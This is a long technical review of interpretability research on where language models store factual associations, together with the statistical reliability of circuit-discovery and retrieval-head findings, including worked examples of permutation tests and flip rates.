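Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring single vectors had large effects at two sites. The late site, at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, was no surprise, because the model reads its answer from there. The early site was at the last token of the subject, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points. (The appendix puts the restored probability at 15.0%, a gain of only 6.5 points, so a replicator should not expect to match the exact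 figure.)

Meng and colleagues then restored the output of the MLP or attention blocks alone. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks, with the window centred on layer 17, and at 1.6 points for attention. In a further test, called severing, they restored the residual stream but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers still did. This suggests that the early vectors identify the subject and that the middle MLP blocks must process them before the model can produce the answer.

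"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that middle-layer MLP blocks recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Later papers often call the same region "early". Layer 17 of 48, for example, is about a third of the way up, so the difference between "middle" and "early" does not necessarily mean the papers disagree.

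The 2022 paper already contained exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last subject token. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention weights may store more of the facts in those models, or that models with fewer layers have to process the subject's name within a layer or two. Zhang and Nanda hardly saw the MLP peak when they replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise, so the peak's sharpness also depends on the noise.

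### Recall in stages

Causal tracing shows where restoring a vector helps the model recover the answer, but not how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied that process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, testing GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

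The first experiment blocked the last token from attending to other tokens in a window of layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention in earlier layers to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore receives information from the relation first and from the subject afterwards.

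To see what information about the subject had accumulated by then, they translated the vector at the last subject token into vocabulary entries. They measured the attributes rate, the share of the top 50 entries that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top entries included "Marvel" and "Stark". Setting ten layers of early MLP outputs at that token to zero cut the rate in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

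In their last experiment, Geva and colleagues looked for the step that picks out one answer. For 68.2% of the prompts, the model's final answer was the top vocabulary entry in at least one attention block's update to the last token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. Before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than copy an answer that is already prominent. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights map the subject's tokens to the answer.

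These results, which use a different measurement, support the claim that early MLP blocks store facts, but they weaken the claim that MLP blocks alone do so. The attributes rate counts words associated with the subject, whether or not they answer the question. It shows that early MLP blocks supply knowledge about Iron Man. Upper attention heads may supply part of the link between Iron Man and a particular answer.

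### Whether editing a fact confirms its location

Meng and colleagues also supported their claim by changing facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a memory that turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which holds its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then updates the matrix:

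$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \quad \text{so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Here $C$ describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is the correction needed to reach $v_*$. In a standard test on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best at the layers where its tracing effect is largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They edited each fact at nine layers and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

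Stronger tracing effects at a layer did not predict more successful edits there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 still worked.

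The correlation at layer 6 is weak evidence on its own, because ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase there, which left almost nothing for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship with other measures of success, other editing methods, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across these goals and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in success. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

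Hase and colleagues see tracing as a way to find where a model's representations carry a fact, which may not be where an intervention can best change the output. They therefore did not conclude that the tracing maps were wrong. Layers add to a shared stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

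Storing a fact and being a good place to edit it are therefore different properties, so neither the failed prediction nor ROME's success shows whether the traced location is correct. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, an architecture without separate attention and MLP blocks. A successful edit there would likewise show that a matrix can hold a new fact, but not that it held the old one.

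*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that localisation can help editing if it finds the components that supply a fact, rather than those that turn the fact into the required output format. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to select the formatting components, and edits to them often fail when the prompt's format changes. Edits to the components that supply the fact were more robust. This is a reason to doubt that Hase and colleagues' result applies to every localisation method, but it doesn't show that causal tracing identifies good places to edit.

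More recent work suggests that an edit can succeed without replacing the stored fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that edited models still encode the original facts, but excessive attention prevents the models from outputting them. A sparse mask trained on a small set of edits recovered the original facts for edits outside that set.

### The test in other model families

The evidence in these debates came mainly from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further by distillation.

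They ran three kinds of test at the last subject token. The first restored clean activations in a noisy run, as Meng and colleagues had done. The second applied severing to the layers where each block type's effects were most concentrated. The third, a knockout test, set the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP blocks to zero and measured a version of the attributes rate. This version accepted any of the top 50 tokens whose meaning was close enough, according to a separate language model, instead of requiring exact matches with words from Wikipedia.

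The table gives the results for the four models in the main comparison. The severing columns show how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

| Model | Larger early effect in restoration | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing MLP | Early blocks emphasised by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31% | 70% | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 11% | 89% | MLP |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% | Attention |
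| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 84% | Attention |

Choe and colleagues conclude that GPT and LLaMA models recall facts mainly in early MLP layers, while Qwen and its DeepSeek derivative rely more on early attention layers. Two of their three tests support this difference, but in the severing test, MLP blocks matter about as much in Qwen as in LLaMA, and attention hardly matters in either.

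They trust the knockout more, reasoning that information can take another route when an experimenter severs one attention layer. Another reason to think the severing test understates attention is that it restores only the last subject token and leaves the earlier ones noisy. For a name like "Space Needle", attention at the last token would be drawing on a corrupted "Space" anyway, so freezing that attention removes little.

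The knockout can err in the opposite direction, because recall would fail without early attention even if MLP blocks stored every fact. The last token of "Space Needle" would have no access to "Space", so the model could not identify the building or recall facts about it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attention effects are concentrated in one early layer. The model may combine the name's tokens there, and a five-layer knockout would remove that whole step.

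Choe and colleagues partly tested this explanation with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Restoring early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen than in the GPT and LLaMA models, so assembling a name from several tokens cannot be the whole explanation. But an attention head can also read from its own position. Restoring the head's output may return a usable copy of the subject's identity, which MLP blocks then use to look up the fact. The experiment therefore shows that early attention helps with recall in Qwen, but not that attention weights store the fact.

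### How well the comparison was matched

All prompts came from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built. In the main tests, Choe and colleagues sampled 100 facts that a model completed correctly, so the facts may have differed between models. For the single-token control, they rewrote the prompts so that all models gave the same predictions.

The four main models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so total size doesn't explain their differences well. Their depths vary more. Knocking out one type of block across a five-layer window affects 31% of the layers in LLaMA-3.2-1B but only 10% of those in GPT-2 XL. A window covering the same fraction of each model's layers would be fairer.

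Choe and colleagues set the noise in every model to three times the standard deviation of the subject's input vectors. The same rule can do different amounts of damage in different models, and they measured effects as raw changes in probability, so it is unsafe to compare the size of Qwen's attention effect with LLaMA's. Comparing attention with MLP blocks inside one model is safer, although the type and strength of the noise could still favour one of them.

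The additional models also make the division between families less clear. GPT-2 Large had a strong early attention effect in the restoration test. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no clear attention effect in that test, but knocking out its early attention layers substantially reduced the rate. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results, and both block types mattered in the 14-billion-parameter model.

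Eight of the 17 models are Qwen models or derivatives of them, so their evidence for the attention pattern comes from a single lineage. Choe and colleagues compared the width of the MLP blocks, the number and type of attention heads, and the tokenizers, but none of these consistently separated the Qwen models from the others. The pattern may come from training data or methods instead, so attributing it to Qwen's architecture would be premature.

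### When the subject is a picture

A vision-language model can be given a similar recall task without the subject's name in the prompt. It might be given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country the glacier is in. Many such models connect an image encoder to an existing language model through a small adapter. In *Too Late to Recall* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues tested whether these models can still use the language model's mechanism for recalling facts.

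Researchers gave 14 vision-language models 1,000 questions each, counting only questions where the model had correctly identified the subject of the image. Eleven answered less accurately from the image than the corresponding language model did from the subject's name. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19%, while the Llama 2 model it was built on scored 30%.

To locate recall, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients instead of running every patch. They examined five language models (three from the Llama family, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B) and each model's vision-language counterpart, using 100 correctly answered questions per model.

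All five language models had the same two sites. The early site covered attention and MLP blocks at the subject's tokens, and the later site covered both at the last tokens of the prompt. The vision-language versions of Qwen and Gemma also had both sites, but the three LLaVA-style models, all built on Llama, had only the later site.

The proposed explanation is that LLaVA-style models recognise the subject too late for the early MLP blocks to use that information. Simple classifiers could identify the pictured object from Qwen's and Gemma's activations in every layer, but from those of the LLaVA-style models only in the middle to late layers.

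Venhoff and colleagues tested this by inserting early MLP outputs from the original language models into the LLaVA-style vision-language models. They used questions that the language model answered correctly and the vision-language model got wrong. These insertions corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions and 13% when they moved the vision-language model's own later activations to earlier layers.

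The 19-point advantage over random positions is good evidence that missing early MLP outputs cause some of the errors. The advantage may be somewhat too large, because it is the best result from several ranges of layers. Most of the wrong answers remained wrong, so late recognition is probably not the only problem.

The result adds a condition to the original claim, because a tracing map describes how a model processes a particular kind of input. A missing early site therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost or moved the facts. The LLaVA-style models may still store them in their early MLP blocks but be unable to retrieve them when the input is a picture.

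### Whether the two studies conflict

Choe and colleagues found that Qwen behaves differently from GPT and LLaMA models, while Venhoff and colleagues found the same two sites in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Both findings can be true because Venhoff and colleagues' early site includes attention and MLP blocks, and Choe and colleagues compare these two types of block within that site. Attention could contribute more than MLP blocks in Qwen and less in Llama without changing the number of sites.

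Their measurements differ in ways that make a direct comparison difficult:

| | Choe and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Last subject token | All tokens of the subject |
| Noise | Three standard deviations in every model | Tuned so that each model's output changes by a similar amount |
| Measure | Probability of the right answer, or share of related words | Change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens |
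| Method | Restoration, severing and knockout | Estimates from gradients, then patching in LLaVA-style models |

After tuning, Venhoff and colleagues used two standard deviations for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B, so Choe and colleagues' fixed rule would have disturbed both models more strongly. However, Venhoff and colleagues scored blocks by the absolute size of their effect, which cannot distinguish a block that helps the right answer from one that works against it. They also patched MLP outputs only into models built on Llama, so their causal evidence for early MLP blocks doesn't cover Qwen, the family in dispute.

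*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by tracing facts in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two ordinary language models, one of them Qwen. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Noise damaged the models to very different degrees, so the study divided each effect by the size of the damage.

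In all four models, the main early site was in the MLP blocks at the last subject token, and knocking out those blocks supported this location. Early attention also made a smaller contribution in Qwen and Dream, but these are not independent cases because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights. The Qwen result is consistent with Choe and colleagues' claim that the model uses early attention, but contradicts their claim that attention contributes more than the MLP blocks.

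### What remains of the claim

The best-supported claim is that early-to-middle MLP blocks help a model recall facts when the prompt names the subject in text. The evidence comes from GPT, Llama and Qwen models, and the severing results make it hard to dismiss the role of MLP blocks even in Qwen. The last subject token is usually the most informative position, but some names depend on an earlier token. Choe and colleagues found that, for single-token subjects, part of the effect moved to the token after the subject.

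The claim that MLP blocks are the only store has not held up. Geva and colleagues found links between subjects and answers in the weights of upper attention heads, and early attention plays some role in Qwen. The average tracing map also does not show where a model stores a particular fact or where an engineer should edit it.

It is still unclear whether early attention in Qwen supplies facts or only identifies the subject for the MLP blocks, which then retrieve the facts. A replicator could test this by replacing the subject with another of the same token length, then restoring the early attention outputs at its last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. If the right answer returns, attention can supply the fact without those MLP blocks, but if it returns only when the MLP outputs are allowed to change, attention is supplying their input.

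The reverse test would restore the MLP outputs while holding attention at its corrupted values. Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA-3.2-1B would be a suitable pair if the test used the same facts, corruption that damaged both models to a similar degree, and windows covering the same fraction of each model. The 84% loss from severing Qwen's MLP blocks suggests that attention mainly supplies their input, but that experiment restored the whole residual stream, so it could not isolate what attention contributes.

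## Measuring how far the answer depends on samples and analysts' choices

Before attributing a disagreement, such as the one over factual recall in Qwen, to differences between the models, a replicator needs to know how much two careful analyses of the same model would disagree.

Two analysts may draw different prompts from the same source, for example by generating new random passphrases. They may also word the prompts differently or choose different settings, such as the detection method, the score threshold or the type of ablation.

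The best measurements of this variation come from circuit discovery, which is related to head detection. A circuit is a set of connections, called edges, between attention heads and MLP blocks that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on a task. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 edges (counting query, key and value inputs separately), so two circuits can differ in far more ways than two lists of heads can.

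### Drawing new prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) replaced the activation of one edge at a time in GPT-2 small and recorded how much the output changed on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 would typically vary by about 0.05 between prompts. Testing every edge this way is slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. With those estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

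An average score can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, or 5% of the mean for a typical exact score. The cut-off is a bigger problem, because a small error can move an edge with a borderline score into or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, and ran circuit discovery on each. They did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: copying a name, choosing a singular or plural verb, and naming a later year than the one in the prompt. On average, two circuits had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.561, and the Llama circuits varied more than those in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues tentatively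 suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

Lists of retrieval heads are more stable than this. Zhang and colleagues ran their QRHead method on three separate sets of 128 search questions. Any two of the top 64 lists shared 51 to 53 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 50 to 57 in Qwen2.5-7B. Two random lists would share about 4 or 5. The Jaccard overlaps range from 0.64 to 0.80, and only one of the six pairs reaches 0.8. But this test is stricter than a bootstrap, whose datasets share many prompts. Switching lists changed the average document-ranking score by at most 0.3 points, so the heads that differed between lists mattered little for that use.

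Part of the instability in circuits comes from the scoring formula, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The standard method, EAP-IG, moves the input from a corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. It averages the gradient of the output measure $M$ over the steps and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation $a$. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step:

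$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a},\qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. CEAP gives the edge a score of 0.9, which is its actual contribution, while EAP-IG gives it 0.5.

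Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each set in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped across sets at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. Some of the instability is therefore due to error in the estimates rather than a property of the models.

Another remedy is to leave borderline components undecided. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues delete prompts at random many times and rerun the discovery algorithm on what remains. They keep a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, reject it if more than that share exclude it, and otherwise abstain. With high confidence, the decisions they do make would survive any change of up to $r$ prompts:

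$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Here $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each prompt. With $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ both at 0.9, $r$ is 4. The guarantee is useful against a few odd prompts but far too weak to cover a replication with an entirely new set. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges with the same or higher accuracy.

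Resampling one dataset also can't reveal that a result depends on where the data came from. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a preregistered study of the Mamba-2 architecture, repeated 102 of its conditions on a second collection of texts. One effect, involving line breaks, was specific to the first collection. When needle tests reuse the same three needles, bootstrapping individual prompts also makes the head scores look more certain than they are. Resampling needles, each with all its prompts, would be more accurate, but it requires many more than three needles.

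### Changing the wording

Prompt wording seems to affect the circuits less than sampling does. When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased their prompts, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.799, much higher than under the bootstrap. The comparison is slightly uneven because they did not paraphrase the verb task.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher found the opposite. They took 1,000 prompts for the verb task, written in several templates, and identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt separately. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the other two tasks.

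The two results are compatible if each template has its own circuit. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, which usually mix templates, and the average can stay much the same after paraphrasing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows how averaging can hide such differences. When the study mixed prompts from two tasks that a model handles through distinct mechanisms, existing methods returned a single circuit that scored well. The paper recommends grouping prompts by their scores before averaging. For retrieval heads, this would mean computing scores separately for "What is the secret passphrase?" and "Complete the sentence: the secret passphrase is", and pooling them only if the two lists of heads agree.

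Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a circuit covering a whole task may be unattainable, because people can word a task in countless ways. Most of their evidence concerns which edges the circuits contain and doesn't show that the computations differ. They also report one intervention that failed to transfer. When they patched a circuit found on one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

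Scores for single prompts can also mislead. A common measure of how badly a circuit matches the full model is

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the output measure between the corrupted and the clean prompt. For one prompt, $U$ rose to about 80 at some circuit sizes, although most prompts from the same template scored well. Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced such values to the denominator. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, $U$ is 20, yet the gap is only 0.2. The same problem affects patching results expressed as a share of the effect restored, so a replicator should report the raw change as well.

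### Why heads in one layer are not independent

Some claims, such as Bayram's finding about query weights, compare retrieval heads with other heads. A model with 1,024 heads provides fewer than 1,024 independent observations, because heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and many properties of heads change with depth. If retrieval heads are common in layers where every head has large query weights, they will have large query weights on average even if retrieval is unrelated to weight size.

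An invented model has two layers of four heads, with query weights of 5, 6, 7 and 8 in the first layer and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the second. The retrieval heads have weights 5, 6, 8 and 3. Their mean weight is 5.5 and the mean of the others is 3.5, but three of the four retrieval heads are in the first layer, where all the weights are higher than in the second.

The layer-clustered permutation test in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* takes account of this:

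1. Calculate the difference between the mean of the retrieval heads and the mean of the others. In the invented model, it is 2.0.
2. Shuffle the labels "retrieval" and "other" among the heads of each layer, so that every layer keeps its number of retrieval heads.
3. Calculate the difference again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. Bayram used 10,000 shuffles.
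5. Find the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

In the invented model, 10 of the 16 possible arrangements give a difference of 2.0 or more, so the p-value is 0.63. The shuffled differences also average exactly 2.0, so the layers account for all of the original difference.

One of Bayram's results was no longer statistically significant after the correction. In LLaMA-2-7B, the query weights of retrieval heads were higher than those of other heads by almost half a standard deviation. A test that treats the heads as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007 for this difference, but the clustered test gives 0.43. The differences in OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5-7B remained significant under the clustered test, with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.0003.

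Bayram also reports a p-value of 0.9998 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and interprets it as no effect. But if the labels made no difference, a p-value that close to 1 would be about as rare as one of 0.0002. The shuffled differences need not centre on zero, as in the invented model. If the test compared absolute differences without allowing for this, a real effect in the direction opposite to the layer trend could produce such a value. Bayram's separate correlation, which adjusts for layers, is −0.15 for LLaMA, not far from Qwen's −0.21. A replicator should measure how far the real difference is from the average of the shuffled ones, and test for deviations in either direction.

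The clustered test can't test claims about depth. It keeps the number of retrieval heads in each layer fixed, so it would give the same result whether the heads were in early or late layers. A general claim that retrieval heads are in late layers needs a test across many independent model lineages.

### Testing many heads and many models

A researcher who tests each of 1,024 heads at the usual 0.05 level should expect about 51 to pass by chance, even if none retrieves anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a well-known neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain to argue for correcting for the number of tests.

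The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) applied it to a search for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has appeared before, which gave a threshold of 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. The study found four candidates, but further controls showed that one responded to repeated openings of any kind. A head that passes a corrected test is unlikely to have done so by chance, but a separate experiment is still needed to establish what the head does.

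In a model with 1,024 heads, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00005. A permutation test with 10,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value much below 0.0001, so no head could pass, however strong its effect. Testing every head this way needs at least 20,000 shuffles, and preferably many more.

For his comparison of four models, Bayram used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among accepted results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ of $m$ with $0.05\,k/m$. With four models, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The results for OLMo-2 (0.0001) and Qwen (0.0003) pass, and those for the two LLaMA models (0.43 and 0.9998) don't.

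These corrections cover only the tests that a researcher reports, so they don't allow for other detectors that someone tried and left out.

### Running every defensible analysis

Analysts' choices can be small enough to miss. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) detected retrieval heads using the same number of needle tests and needles as the original retrieval-head study. But it set the score threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.1 and left out a start-of-text marker that the original study inserted with the needle.

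Analysts' choices can have large effects in circuit discovery. Méloux and colleagues varied how they averaged scores and what they patched in when searching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the circuit that names a later year. One configuration produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10, and the two shared 3 edges (an overlap of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. The results for the other two tasks are harder to use because every circuit disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of the prompts.

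A multiverse analysis runs every combination of choices that a competent analyst could defend and reports how often the conclusion changes. Mahale (2026) ran one on GPT-2 small in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint from August, with the same John-and-Mary name-copying task as Zhang and Nanda. Mahale asks whether two analysts would enter the same explanation in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Mahale published the analysis plan before the main run.

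The plan crossed seven ways of scoring edges with seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of corrupted prompt (where the ablation uses one), four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt wordings and five samples of prompts. Each combination is a specification. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour is located (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed).

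The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that give statement $c$. Suppose ten analysts ask where a model retrieves a passphrase. Five say late layers, three say early and two say middle. The sum is $5\times4 + 3\times2 + 2\times1 = 28$ and $N(N-1)$ is 90, so $F = 1 - 28/90 = 0.69$, which means that 31 of the 45 pairs of analysts disagree. With three possible answers, the flip rate for ten analysts can't exceed 0.73, so this group is close to the maximum.

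Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%, where the maximum possible with the nine statements that occurred is 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. The two disagree about location, the part that matters most for a localisation claim.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the layer band still differed in 27.1% of pairs. With two possible answers, a split of 84% to 16% would produce about the same rate.

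The design also shows how far agreement on one setting would help:

| Setting that all analysts share | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.732 |
| Evaluation metric | 0.594 |
| Type of ablation | 0.701 |
| Method of scoring edges | 0.702 |
| Threshold | 0.707 |
| Corrupted prompts | 0.709 |
| Prompt wording | 0.723 |
| Sample of prompts | 0.731 |

Sharing the sample of prompts made almost no difference, although resampling changed circuits considerably in Méloux and colleagues' study. Many of a circuit's edges can change while it stays in the same layer band, which explains part of the contrast. The table shows what happens when analysts share one setting and differ on all the others, so the sample might matter more when two analysts agree on everything else.

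*CIRCUS* (2026) proposes using such disagreement to sort edges into core, contingent and noise, according to how often each edge appears across a set of configurations. A retrieval-head study could report the same frequency for each head, so readers know which heads depend on a particular threshold.

### Discarded analyses and the random baseline

Mahale's 73.2% applies to fewer than half of the planned specifications. The plan had 18,480, but one of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so only 7,561 produced a statement.

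The comprehensiveness metric lost 0.3% of its specifications, while the other three metrics lost 63% to 78%. As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the results instead of the intended quarter. The choice of metric influences the statement more than any other setting, so an even mix could have given a different flip rate. Mahale fixed the rule in advance and reports the imbalance.

To judge whether the discovered circuits contain any information, Mahale also drew random circuits with the same numbers of edges. Among circuits of equal size, the layer band differed in 27.1% of pairs of discovered circuits and 38.2% of pairs of random ones, so circuit discovery does better than chance at finding a location, but not by a wide margin. Across all sizes, the random circuits were more stable than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more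 touches every head and MLP block in the model and so always gives the same statement.

The 27.1% flip rate is an average, and a poor guide to the rate at any particular circuit size. Mahale breaks down a nearly identical rate, 27.5%, by size. Circuits with 10 edges disagreed in 45% of pairs, and they are so numerous that they account for nearly nine-tenths of the disagreeing pairs. Circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges disagreed in more than half of pairs, while those with 5,000 or 10,000 never did.

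The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale registered a plan for a replication on Pythia-160M, with success criteria, but had not run it at the time of the preprint. The flip rate gives every combination in the grid equal weight, even those few researchers would choose.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two analysts could identify different edges and still be describing the same computation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several circuits that support the same task but overlap little, and argues that even a three-edge explanation need not contain a uniquely essential part. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits that differ in this way also differ in what they do.

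The task is close to in-context retrieval. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and must write D. The experiment varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three circuit searches per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found in only one band also helped with tokens from the others. The edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Activations were also interchangeable between bands. Repeated searches within one band produced different circuits too, which suggests that the algorithm picks one of many equivalent sets of edges.

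To check that their tests could find a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. However, the smallest advantage the tests could reliably detect ranged from 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests also didn't cover whether the computation differs by token position, which matters for claims about where retrieval happens in a text.

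Mahale replies with a functional test of the GPT-2 circuits, which should succeed and fail on the same prompts if they are interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but their accuracy alone would produce almost all of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This reply is weaker than it looks because the test shows that many of the circuits can't replace each other, but not that the ones which do the task well work in different ways. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts. If a circuit only has to prefer one name to the other, guessing would do about as well, and two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero. The largest circuits were right on about 95% of prompts and agreed on 92%. Their kappa was low because they made their few mistakes on different prompts, which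 is compatible with a shared mechanism plus some noise.

Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and changed the tokens, while Mahale mainly changed the method. Both studies can be right if changing token frequency doesn't change the mechanism, but some combinations of settings fail to find it.

### What would settle it for retrieval

A study of retrieval heads could combine the two designs in one model, such as Llama-3.1-8B. It would test every combination of several needles and wordings with the main detection methods, thresholds and types of ablation, and record the list of heads each combination produces. Before comparing the lists, it should exclude any whose heads can be removed without substantially lowering retrieval on new prompts, to avoid the problem with Mahale's smallest circuits. The flip rate for the remaining lists would measure how often analysts with working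 lists disagree about the depth of the heads.

The next step is to take two lists that differ and remove the heads that appear on only one of them:

| Why the lists differ | Removing the heads found only on list A | Removing the unshared heads of both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Detection added heads that do no work | Little effect | Little effect |
| Some heads are backups for others | Little effect | Large loss |
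| Different prompts use different mechanisms | Loss mainly on prompts like those that produced list A | Loss on both kinds of prompt |

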